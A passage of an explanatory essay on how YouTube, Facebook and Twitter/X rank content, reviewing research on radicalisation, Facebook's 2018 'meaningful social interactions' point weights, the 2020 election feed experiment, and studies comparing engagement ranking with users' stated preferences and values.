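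*USM* (2024), which is also about another service, describes a correction for uneven response rates called inverse propensity weighting. Suppose 100 fans and 100 casual viewers see a survey. Fifty fans answer, and 45 are satisfied. Only 10 casual viewers answer, and 4 are satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 49 out of 60, or 82%. If each fan's answer counts twice and each casual viewer's answer counts ten times, to make up for the missing answers, the rate falls to 65%. The correction works only if the casual viewers who answered resemble those who didn't. If the most annoyed ones closed the app without answering, 65% is still too high. Goodrow doesn't mention whether YouTube makes any such correction.

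Even if YouTube predicted satisfaction perfectly, it could still recommend videos that mislead viewers or attack others, because people can be very satisfied with such videos. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed out to Bergen and Shaw that recent videos on Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times more likes than dislikes. Goodrow makes the same point about people who enjoy videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore demotes "borderline" videos even if viewers are satisfied with them, and identifies them with a classifier trained on human ratings of accuracy and potential harm. It began demoting them in 2019 and reports a 70% fall in US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to.

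Such demotions do not always cost engagement. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

### How YouTube describes its objective now

In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, told creators that the recommendation system aims for long-term value to the user, judged by whether people return and feel that they got value from the platform. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* reports that he also said no single metric is a good indicator of value, not all time spent is valuable, and the weight given to each metric varies between people, devices and moments. For instance, a like may be more informative on a phone than on a television, where pressing the button takes more effort.

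YouTube published no data with the interview, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the surveys carry. Their weight matters because contented and compulsive viewers both return. YouTube still uses watch time. The tool it introduced in December 2025 to let creators test alternative titles picks the winner by watch time per impression. In June 2026 YouTube replaced the dislike button on Shorts, its short videos, with a heart, which removed one of the simpler ways for viewers to object.

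### The claim that recommendations lead to extremes

The best-known accusation against YouTube is that its recommender turned ordinary viewers into extremists. In February 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that when users showed a political bias, YouTube typically recommended videos with the same bias, often with more extreme views. A month later the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube may be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to recommendations for white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to recommendations for videos about ultramarathons.

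Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish two ideas that such accounts conflate. A filter bubble shows people more of what they already watch, while a rabbit hole shows them increasingly extreme versions of it. Radicalisation also requires that the videos change what people believe.

Early audits seemed to support the accusation. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) followed nearly 6 million commenters across 349 channels and found that people who commented on moderately provocative channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. Recommendations also led from moderately provocative channels to alt-right ones, though not directly from mainstream media to the alt-right. Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) found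 seven studies on extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender. But comment histories can't show whether the recommender led people to a channel or they sought it out themselves.

### How people reach extreme videos

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) uses the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, so most of the data predate YouTube's demotion of borderline videos. Far-right videos did not become more common as sessions of 20 or more videos went on, though they should have if recommendations were drawing people in. People who mainly watched far-right news on YouTube were also about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites.

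The researchers also looked at which page people had visited just before a far-right video. In 36% of cases it was another YouTube video, in 41% an outside website and in 8% YouTube's homepage. They treat only the first group as plausibly due to recommendations, but the homepage also consists largely of recommendations, so 44% would be a fairer upper limit for this sample. For mainstream left-leaning news, the combined share from YouTube videos and the homepage was 51%, which is evidence against the recommender especially favouring the far right. Far-right videos grew from 0.17% to 0.30% of all watch time, while the number of people watching them stayed small.

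Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, also had data on what YouTube recommended. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the suggestions beside them. The researchers used experts' lists to classify some channels as "extremist", such as white supremacist channels, and others as "alternative", a broad group that includes Joe Rogan's. Only 6% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel. People who already subscribed to at least one such channel accounted for 85% of the views, and about half of the views followed a visit to a page outside YouTube.

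To count rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues applied four conditions, each added to the ones before:

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme category than the last video | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
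| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

In the last row, rabbit holes look very rare as a share of viewing but less rare as a share of people. Three percent of YouTube's American audience is several million people. The final two conditions also exclude anyone who subscribed because of an earlier recommendation, possibly years before, and Chen and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. For people already watching an extremist channel, 54% of the recommendations pointed to extremist or alternative channels. That fits a filter bubble around a small audience better than it fits recommendations leading new viewers to extremist channels.

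### Bots that follow the recommendations

Browsing records show only what people chose, so auditors use bots to test what would have happened if people had accepted whatever YouTube recommended. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 automated browsers, each on 100 videos of one political leaning, and then had them follow the "up next" suggestion 20 times.

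The bots ended up in something like a filter bubble. The first homepage recommendation was also very right-wing 65.5% of the time for bots trained on very right-wing videos, and very left-wing 58% of the time for those trained on very left-wing ones. Recommendations barely became more extreme, moving from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very right-wing bots on a scale that ends at 1. Conspiratorial, radical and otherwise problematic channels became more common as the bots followed recommendations, but never exceeded 2.5% of the total. Even so, over 32% of the bots encountered at least one, including up to 40% of the very right-wing bots. Small shares add up over a long session, since a 2.5% chance at each of 20 steps gives about a 40% chance of at least one encounter.

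These results would count against the recommender only if people left to themselves would have watched something milder. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built that comparison into their experiment:

1. They took a real person's history of 120 videos and had four bots watch the first 60, so that YouTube had the same information about each.
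2. One bot went on to watch the person's remaining 60 videos.
3. The other three followed recommendations instead. One took the top suggestion each time, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.
4. The researchers compared how partisan the videos were.

They did this for 125 histories, 93 of them from heavy viewers of far-right videos. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. An extra 20 far-right videos widened the gap between the person and the bot that followed the top suggestion by about 0.06, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. This suggests that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 steered heavy partisans towards more moderate videos.

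The comparison does not fully separate choice from recommendation, though. The real people had chosen what to watch on YouTube while surrounded by its suggestions, and after years of earlier ones. In the experiment, their preference means whatever they watched, which includes any tastes they had already acquired from the recommender.

A second experiment tested whether a user can get away from far-right recommendations. Bots with far-right histories switched to a centrist's viewing, and within about 30 videos far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar. A few remained on the homepage after 90 videos, and they faded more slowly for bots with longer histories. YouTube picks up new interests faster than that. Le Merrer and colleagues found that their bots' homepages changed drastically within three videos. So watching something else still changes the recommendations, at least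 for someone who wants to change them. The bots switched because researchers told them to, but a person whose tastes have shifted has no reason to switch. Many people also don't know about YouTube's more direct controls. In a survey of 274 people, weighted to match American adults on YouTube, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that only 35% knew about the "Don't recommend channel" option.

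The audits also disagree about which way YouTube's recommendations lean politically. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) used 360 logged-in bots and found a left lean. Megan Brown and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues summarise, had real users follow recommendations on their own accounts and found a centre-right lean. The two teams used different accounts and measured ideology differently, so neither result is conclusive.

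### Randomised exposure

Bots have no opinions for recommendations to change, so Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four randomised experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing the next one from four suggestions each time. For some participants, two suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched and two took the other side. The rest got three on the same side and one on the other, a more slanted mix than YouTube's own recommendations.

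The slant lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose by about 12 percentage points, roughly what random clicking would produce, and raised it among liberals by about 6 points. In one experiment it also kept moderates who had started with a liberal video on the site for 7.3 minutes longer, against an average visit of 23 minutes. But it hardly changed participants' opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, most effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the few exceptions were at most 0.05. The fourth experiment assigned people a fixed sequence of videos, and whether the sequence grew more extreme made no detectable difference to their views.

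Twenty-three minutes is a short time to radicalise anyone, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from months or years of viewing. They do show that more one-sided recommendations can change what people choose to watch, and even lengthen their visits, without quickly changing their opinions.

### What the audits cannot see

YouTube's algorithm from before 2019 is gone, and no one outside the company can rebuild it for testing. The browsing panel from 2016 to 2019 recorded what people watched, but not what YouTube recommended to them. Some of the committed subscribers whom Chen and colleagues observed in 2020 could have found the channels they subscribed to through the old recommender, or through the same outside links as everyone else.

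The evidence is also weakest for the people who matter most, those who watch the most extreme content. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 0.6% of participants, or about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. The most extreme group in the counterfactual experiment had 17 histories. The data in both browsing studies and the histories used by the bots came from desktop computers, although Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that about twice as many people used YouTube on phones.

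Newer audits examine other parts of the system. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) describes a test of whether reading political or misleading articles on other sites changes a person's YouTube homepage. If it does, a match between someone's YouTube viewing and their other browsing would be weaker evidence that they chose both freely. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign, using bots with no viewing history. This design isolates what YouTube shows a new visitor, so it cannot capture what a committed viewer sees.

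All of this research is about politics. It doesn't measure whether people were glad they had watched or whether they could stop, which was the issue in the Los Angeles verdict against YouTube.

The failure of the view count is much better documented than anything that came after it, because YouTube saw the problem in its own data and gave up a fifth of its views to fix it. Its managers also accept that watch time includes hours people regret, but they have never published how many. The evidence since 2019 weighs heavily against the claim that recommendations radicalise the typical viewer. Whether they radicalised a small group before then is still disputed. Records of what YouTube recommended in those years to the people who watched the most political videos might settle the question, but the company holds them, if they still exist.

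## Facebook: the 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told users to expect to spend less time on the site. Fortune (2018) reported that the goal for product teams was changing from showing people relevant content to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions". Facebook was now giving less weight to time spent, which YouTube had adopted in place of clicks, and more to conversations, which are arguably closer to what people value. Within a year, Facebook staff were writing memos about how the new measure rewarded quarrels.

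### Two reasons for the change

Facebook's stated reason for the change was users' well-being. A month earlier, two Facebook researchers had summarised the evidence on social media and mood in *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017). In one experiment, students who spent ten minutes reading Facebook felt worse at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends there. In another study, people who sent or received more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness and depression, especially if they were talking to close friends.

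This evidence supports talking to one's friends, and only part of it comes from experiments. It doesn't cover arguing with strangers under a news story. But *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), the announcement by the head of Facebook's News Feed, listed both kinds of conversation among those that would rank higher, giving as examples a friend seeking advice and "a news article or video prompting lots of discussion".

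The second reason was that staff feared users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. This became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents to American regulators and Congress. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on them for the Wall Street Journal. An employee explained in a training video that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," so the two motives didn't have to conflict.

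At first, Facebook seemed to be giving up some of the time people spent on the site. After early changes, including to video recommendations, that time fell by about 5% in the last quarter of 2017, while daily users rose slightly to 1.4 billion (WSHU, 2018).

### Thirty points for a comment

Staff had just over a month to decide how much weight to give a comment relative to a like. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the documents, they asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and learned that the other person mattered more than the type of interaction. They also studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes and others extra comments, to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which was the company's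 second motive. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

At launch, a like earned one point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned five, as did a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, roughly one with at least five different words, earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for closeness, multiplying them by 0.5 for two members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A comment of five different words between strangers was therefore worth nine points, even if it was an insult.

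Suppose two posts compete for a place in Ana's feed. One is a friend's photos of her new garden. The other is an acquaintance's reshare of a claim that the council will abolish parking on Ana's street. The table gives invented counts of what happens for every 100 people who see each post. In this example, friends' interactions count in full, and the people arguing about parking are all strangers.

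| Interaction | Points each | Garden photos | Parking claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 4 (love) | 10 (angry) |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| Points before adjustment | | 110 | 430 |
| Closeness multiplier | | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Score** | | **110** | **129** |

The parking claim wins narrowly, despite the heavy discount for strangers. But Facebook's ranking also had a term that staff called "downstream MSI", after the initials of the new metric. It raised a post's rank if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. Suppose each of the three reshares brings the parking claim to 20 more people, who behave like the first 100. The first 100 viewers lead to 60 more, those 60 lead to 36, and so on. In this simplified version of the term, the expected points come to:

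129 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 129 / (1 − 0.6) = 322.5

Nobody reshares the garden photos, so they stay at 110. If each reshare of the parking claim reached 34 people instead of 20, every round would be larger than the last, and the total would keep growing until the post ran out of new viewers.

The angry reactions, which later made most of the headlines, add little to the parking claim's score. It would still be 114 if they counted for zero points. Most of the score comes from comments, and the formula gave a comment 30 points whether it contained advice or abuse.

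In the Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) found that Zuckerberg had once publicly encouraged people to use the angry reaction on things they disliked. Doing so led Facebook to show them more such content.

### What staff, publishers and parties reported

The change succeeded by most of the company's own figures. Metz describes a November 2019 note in which researchers credited the change with more likes and comments between users, more daily users, more revenue and more time spent looking at the News Feed. Hagey and Horwitz report that total time on Facebook fell, but both can be true if people spent less time on other parts of the platform. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their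 feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were the ones going viral. A list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it, while articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

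In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a Facebook researcher reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and sites. This doesn't prove that the comments caused the clicks, since a shocking story attracts both. But publishers who notice that angry posts do well have a reason to write more of them, whatever the cause.

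Political parties also noticed the effects. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They told the researchers that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

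Both groups had an interest in complaining. Facebook was showing less public content of every kind, and BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Parties also had reason to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning. Still, admitting that four-fifths of a campaign is negative is unflattering, and the parties' accounts agree with each other and with Facebook's click data. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a figure from outside the company, that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. This is weaker evidence because the count starts with the Catalan independence clashes of autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers under any ranking formula.

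If the parties were right, the feed drifted because the people writing for it adapted to the formula.

### The repairs

Staff proposed many changes to the formula. The outcomes of the best-documented ones were mixed:

| Proposal | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| Give angry reactions less weight | Cut all reactions from 5 to 4 points in 2018; rejected a separate, lower value for anger in 2019; cut all reactions to 1.5 in 2020, then anger to 0 that September |
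| Remove the downstream term | Removed it for civic and health posts in spring 2020; Zuckerberg declined to go much further |
| Ignore one-character comments, which had earned 15 points | Adopted in autumn 2020 |
| Limit the weight of live video, which could reach 600 | Capped it at 60 after the Capitol riot of January 2021 |
| Remove the angry button | Kept the button |

Early tests had shown that weakening the downstream term reduced the spread of false posts. In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change. He was open to testing it, she told colleagues afterwards, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." He was therefore judging the repair by the metric it was meant to correct, so if angry comments were inflating the count of meaningful interactions, any repair that worked would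 lower the count and look like a loss. Facebook's ranking team had also concluded in early 2019 that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to get people to open the app more often.

Facebook's handling of the angry reaction shows how this caution could harm users. By 2019 its data scientists knew that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and low-quality political news. Anger was also the least used reaction, with 429 million clicks a week compared with 63 billion likes, so the company had little engagement to lose. When it finally set the reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change.

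Another safeguard failed for posts with extremely high scores. When Facebook's systems classified a post as harmful, they could halve its score, which was enough to bury an ordinary post with a few hundred points. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved. In terms of the value basin, the correction worked on posts near the bottom but not on those already outside it.

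Facebook disputed the press's account. *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), by the company's head of global affairs, accused the Journal of cherry-picking quotations and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than the problem itself, but it didn't discuss the 2018 metric. A spokeswoman told CNN that the metric had not been a "sea change", since Facebook already ranked by likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested three strengths of it before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people exploit any optimisation and that the company employs a team to limit the damage. A spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions.

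The memos were about publishers and parties turning negative, and Stone was answering a bigger accusation. Clegg's point about trade-offs is fair in principle, and Hagey and Horwitz don't say how much engagement the wider downstream fix would have lost. His point is much less convincing for the angry reaction, where the feared loss of engagement never appeared.

### The 2020 election experiment

The leaked documents can't show whether ranking changed what users believed. The best evidence on that question is an experiment that university researchers ran with Meta, Facebook's parent company, around the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led the study, published in *Science* in 2023. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). For three months from 24 September, a randomly chosen group saw a reverse-chronological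 feed while the others kept the ranked one.

NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (2023) summarised the results in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Cunningham and colleagues report that time on Facebook fell by 20% with the chronological feed. Participants spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

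On Facebook, the chronological feed increased content from untrustworthy sources, which made up 2.6% of feeds on average, by 68.8%. It reduced uncivil posts, which made up 3.2%, by 43%. This is what one would expect if the ranking system demoted untrustworthy sources but promoted arguments, although the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The groups did not differ significantly in how far apart they stood on issues, how much they disliked the other side, or how much they knew about politics. In a parallel experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from some Facebook feeds. Those users saw less than half as much political news and 30.6% less content from untrustworthy sources. Their polarisation again didn't measurably change, but they knew less about the news. Facebook's data scientists had found misinformation to be unusually common among reshares. Guess points out that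 reshares contain even more trustworthy news than misinformation, so removing all of them removes both.

The result counts against the idea that ranked feeds were making ordinary Americans more partisan month by month. It is less informative about the 2018 formula, because by the time the experiment began, Facebook had already removed the downstream term for civic and health posts and was reducing the angry reaction's weight to zero. The participants had also used ranked feeds for years. The researchers suggest that three months may have been too short, and PsyPost (2026) reports that an experiment on X did find that the feed algorithm changed political opinions.

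According to an analysis in Tech Policy Press, a chronological Facebook feed would mix posts from every group a user belongs to with posts from friends, and would not penalize accounts that post constantly. A ranking system can therefore easily do better than the chronological feed it is compared with.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

The ranked feed also changed while the researchers were measuring it. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, some meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that readers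 of the experiment's results could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

By a rough calculation, the ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed without the emergency measures, but its advantage would have been about half as large. If the chronological feed's untrustworthy share is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is about 59. If the emergency measures had cut that share by 24% throughout the study, it would have been 59 / 0.76, or about 78, without them.

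The true correction could be smaller, because the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began only on 3 November, nearly halfway through the experiment. It could also be larger, because a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. So the critique makes the finding about misinformation considerably less certain. It is less directly relevant to polarisation, although Bagchi and colleagues suggest that other results might not replicate under a different feed.

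*Science* did not correct the paper. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, an editor said that no correction was warranted, but that the journal cared about how people cited the paper with another election coming. Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions. According to CJR, some of the project's researchers had already objected in 2023 to how Clegg presented the findings on Meta's behalf. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

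Platforms do not have to register changes to their algorithms in advance, as academics can with experiments. Bagchi and colleagues note that the timing and effects of most of the 63 measures are still not public. They add that a company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed for the study, though they do not accuse Meta of doing so.

### The posts that both groups saw

Even if the ranked feed had been perfectly stable, the experiment would have missed the effect that the Polish party described. Suppose the formula led the party to increase its share of negative posts from 50% before 2018 to 80% afterwards. A participant with a chronological feed sees the party's posts as they come, so 80% of them are negative. A participant with a ranked feed sees the posts most likely to draw comments, of which perhaps 85% are negative. The experiment measures the difference of 5 percentage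 points between the two groups. The formula's whole effect on the second participant is 35 points, but the experiment misses 30 of them because both groups saw the party's increase in negative posts.

Friends can similarly blur the comparison. Iyer notes that people in the chronological group saw posts from friends whose own feeds were still ranked, so the algorithm could still influence what they saw through what those friends chose to pass on. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials work well for studying outcomes that arise separately in each person, but poorly for studying polarisation across a society.

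None of this shows that the formula polarised anyone. Parties may have turned negative for other reasons, and voters may have ignored them. Finding out would require changing the formula for whole countries and watching what parties and publishers write. Facebook came close to doing this by accident. When the new metric began reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, Facebook looked for places where a different mix might work better, and by the end of September 2018 it had identified 11 countries for a blend of MSI and more recommended video. Parties and publishers post in public, so a researcher could still compare what they wrote before and after the change in those countries and in the rest, though the evidence would be rough because Facebook didn't choose the 11 at random.

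## Twitter and X: feeds compared with what users say they want

X, called Twitter until July 2023, offers each user two home feeds. The "For you" tab shows posts picked by the ranking algorithm, many of them from strangers. The "Following" tab shows the newest posts first. Researchers can therefore compare the two feeds for the same person without the company's help, which was not possible in the Facebook election experiment. They can also ask users which posts they wanted to see.

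### Ten ranked tweets and the ten newest

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in a random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own, and for political tweets they also judged the slant and the hostility. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like this one on Twitter, which was scored as −1 for "no", 0 for "indifferent" and 1 for "yes".

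The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the political side their authors oppose (by 0.24 SD). Among political tweets, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets made readers angrier (by 0.27 SD) but also happier (by 0.12 SD), and left them with a lower opinion of their political opponents. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, a language model, rated the tweets, so it doesn't come only from participants misreading the other side.

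Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 SD. In a preprint of the same paper, Milli and colleagues (2023) gave the raw averages as 0.53 for the ranked feed and 0.51 for the chronological one, a difference of roughly one tweet moving from "indifferent" to "yes" in every five feeds. For political tweets, participants preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 SD, with averages of 0.52 for that feed and 0.47 for the ranked one, even though sorting by date uses no information about a reader's tastes beyond the accounts they follow. Both averages are well above zero, so people still wanted more of the algorithm's political tweets than they rejected.

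In Twitter's own A/B tests, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. The company kept a control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts on a chronological feed, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). Cunningham and colleagues report that in long-term experiments of this kind on several platforms, time spent and retention stayed substantially lower in the chronological groups for months or years.

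For the feed as a whole, engagement and stated preference moved in the same direction, although stated preference hardly changed. They conflict only over politics, where the comparison is incomplete because the time figures cover the whole site and come from different people. The result resembles the two-selves model, in which sessions grow longer without each item becoming more valuable. It would also fit a feed that people use more because it is more entertaining, even though its political content is worse. Nearly half of the participants said they mainly used Twitter for entertainment.

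The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall, and rating twenty tweets one by one is not much like scrolling. The study also covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether a worse opinion of political opponents lasts beyond the survey.

### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated an alternative feed. Of the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten with the highest stated preference, breaking ties at random. The table compares Twitter's ranking with this feed and a variant of it. All figures are differences from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

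| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, less hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Out-group animosity | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Anger felt by readers | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness felt by readers | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Stated preference, all tweets | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

The large gains in stated preference are true by construction, because the simulation picked tweets using the same answers it then used to measure those gains. The falls in anger and hostility are real findings, because people could have said they wanted the angriest tweets but mostly didn't.

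But the calmer, stated-preference feed contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents than either of the real feeds. Twitter's ranking had raised the opponents' share of political tweets from 11% to 16%. The stated-preference feed also cut attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side made up 33% of political tweets, about the same as the 34% under Twitter's ranking, so people were not objecting to hostility in general.

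The variant in the last column lowers a hostile tweet's score by half a point. A hostile tweet that the reader wanted now scores 0.5, still above every tweet she was indifferent to. The penalty therefore only changes the order of tweets she rated equally, and the feed matches people's answers as well as before. Yet it halves the share of political tweets attacking the other side, to 17%, without showing readers more of their own side. This was possible because there were enough non-hostile tweets that people wanted just as much.

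The small pool of tweets may partly explain the loss of opposing voices. The algorithm chose about half of the twenty tweets because it expected them to draw engagement, so a reader who would have welcomed a civil opponent may not have had one to choose. Readers also judged each tweet separately, whereas in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged their feeds as a whole and weighed the balance of perspectives. Someone could want a fifth of her political feed to come from the other side and still answer "no" to each tweet from that side. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed on Twitter as long.

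### Personal values and angry replies

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people what they care about in life, rather than asking them about individual tweets to learn what they want from Twitter. They used a scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that distinguishes 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, security and hedonism. Researchers have tested the scale across many cultures.

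In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party, rated their own values and installed a browser extension that recorded both of their feeds. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from an account the participant followed more likely to appear in the For you feed.

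To compare a person's values with a feed, they used a rank correlation. It equals 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example for Ana with only five values:

| Value | Ana's own ranking | How often followed accounts express it | How much the algorithm boosts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Nature | 2 | 1 | 3 |
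| Independence | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Achievement | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Tradition | 5 | 4 | 1 |

For each value, take the difference d between Ana's rank and the other rank. With n values and no ties, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 8 for the accounts she follows, giving a correlation of 0.6, and to 28 for the algorithm's boosts, giving −0.4. Ana has chosen accounts that broadly suit her, but the algorithm boosts the ones among their posts that suit her least.

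The actual average correlations had the same signs but were much weaker. Participants' values correlated at 0.30 with the posts of the accounts they followed, and at −0.15 with what the algorithm boosted. The algorithm tended to favour posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a related experiment in which ranking feeds by values that users had picked produced an order unrelated to the engagement ranking.

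To find out why, Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants did on X for the next 24 hours. These are the average correlations with participants' own values:

| Posts that… | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| the algorithm boosted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| the algorithm boosted, in a second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| participants liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| participants reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
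| participants replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what matched their values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values, and for Democrats the relation was slightly negative. Suppose Ana follows her city's mayor, whom she strongly dislikes. She likes three posts about a new park and replies once to tell the mayor that the new parking charges are a disgrace. The model now estimates that she is more likely to reply to posts like the mayor's. Because replies carry a large weight in the ranking, those posts move up her feed, where she sees more of them and finds more to object to.

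Replies made up 6.8% of engagement in the study, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At 27 times, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight if every other action counted the same as a like.

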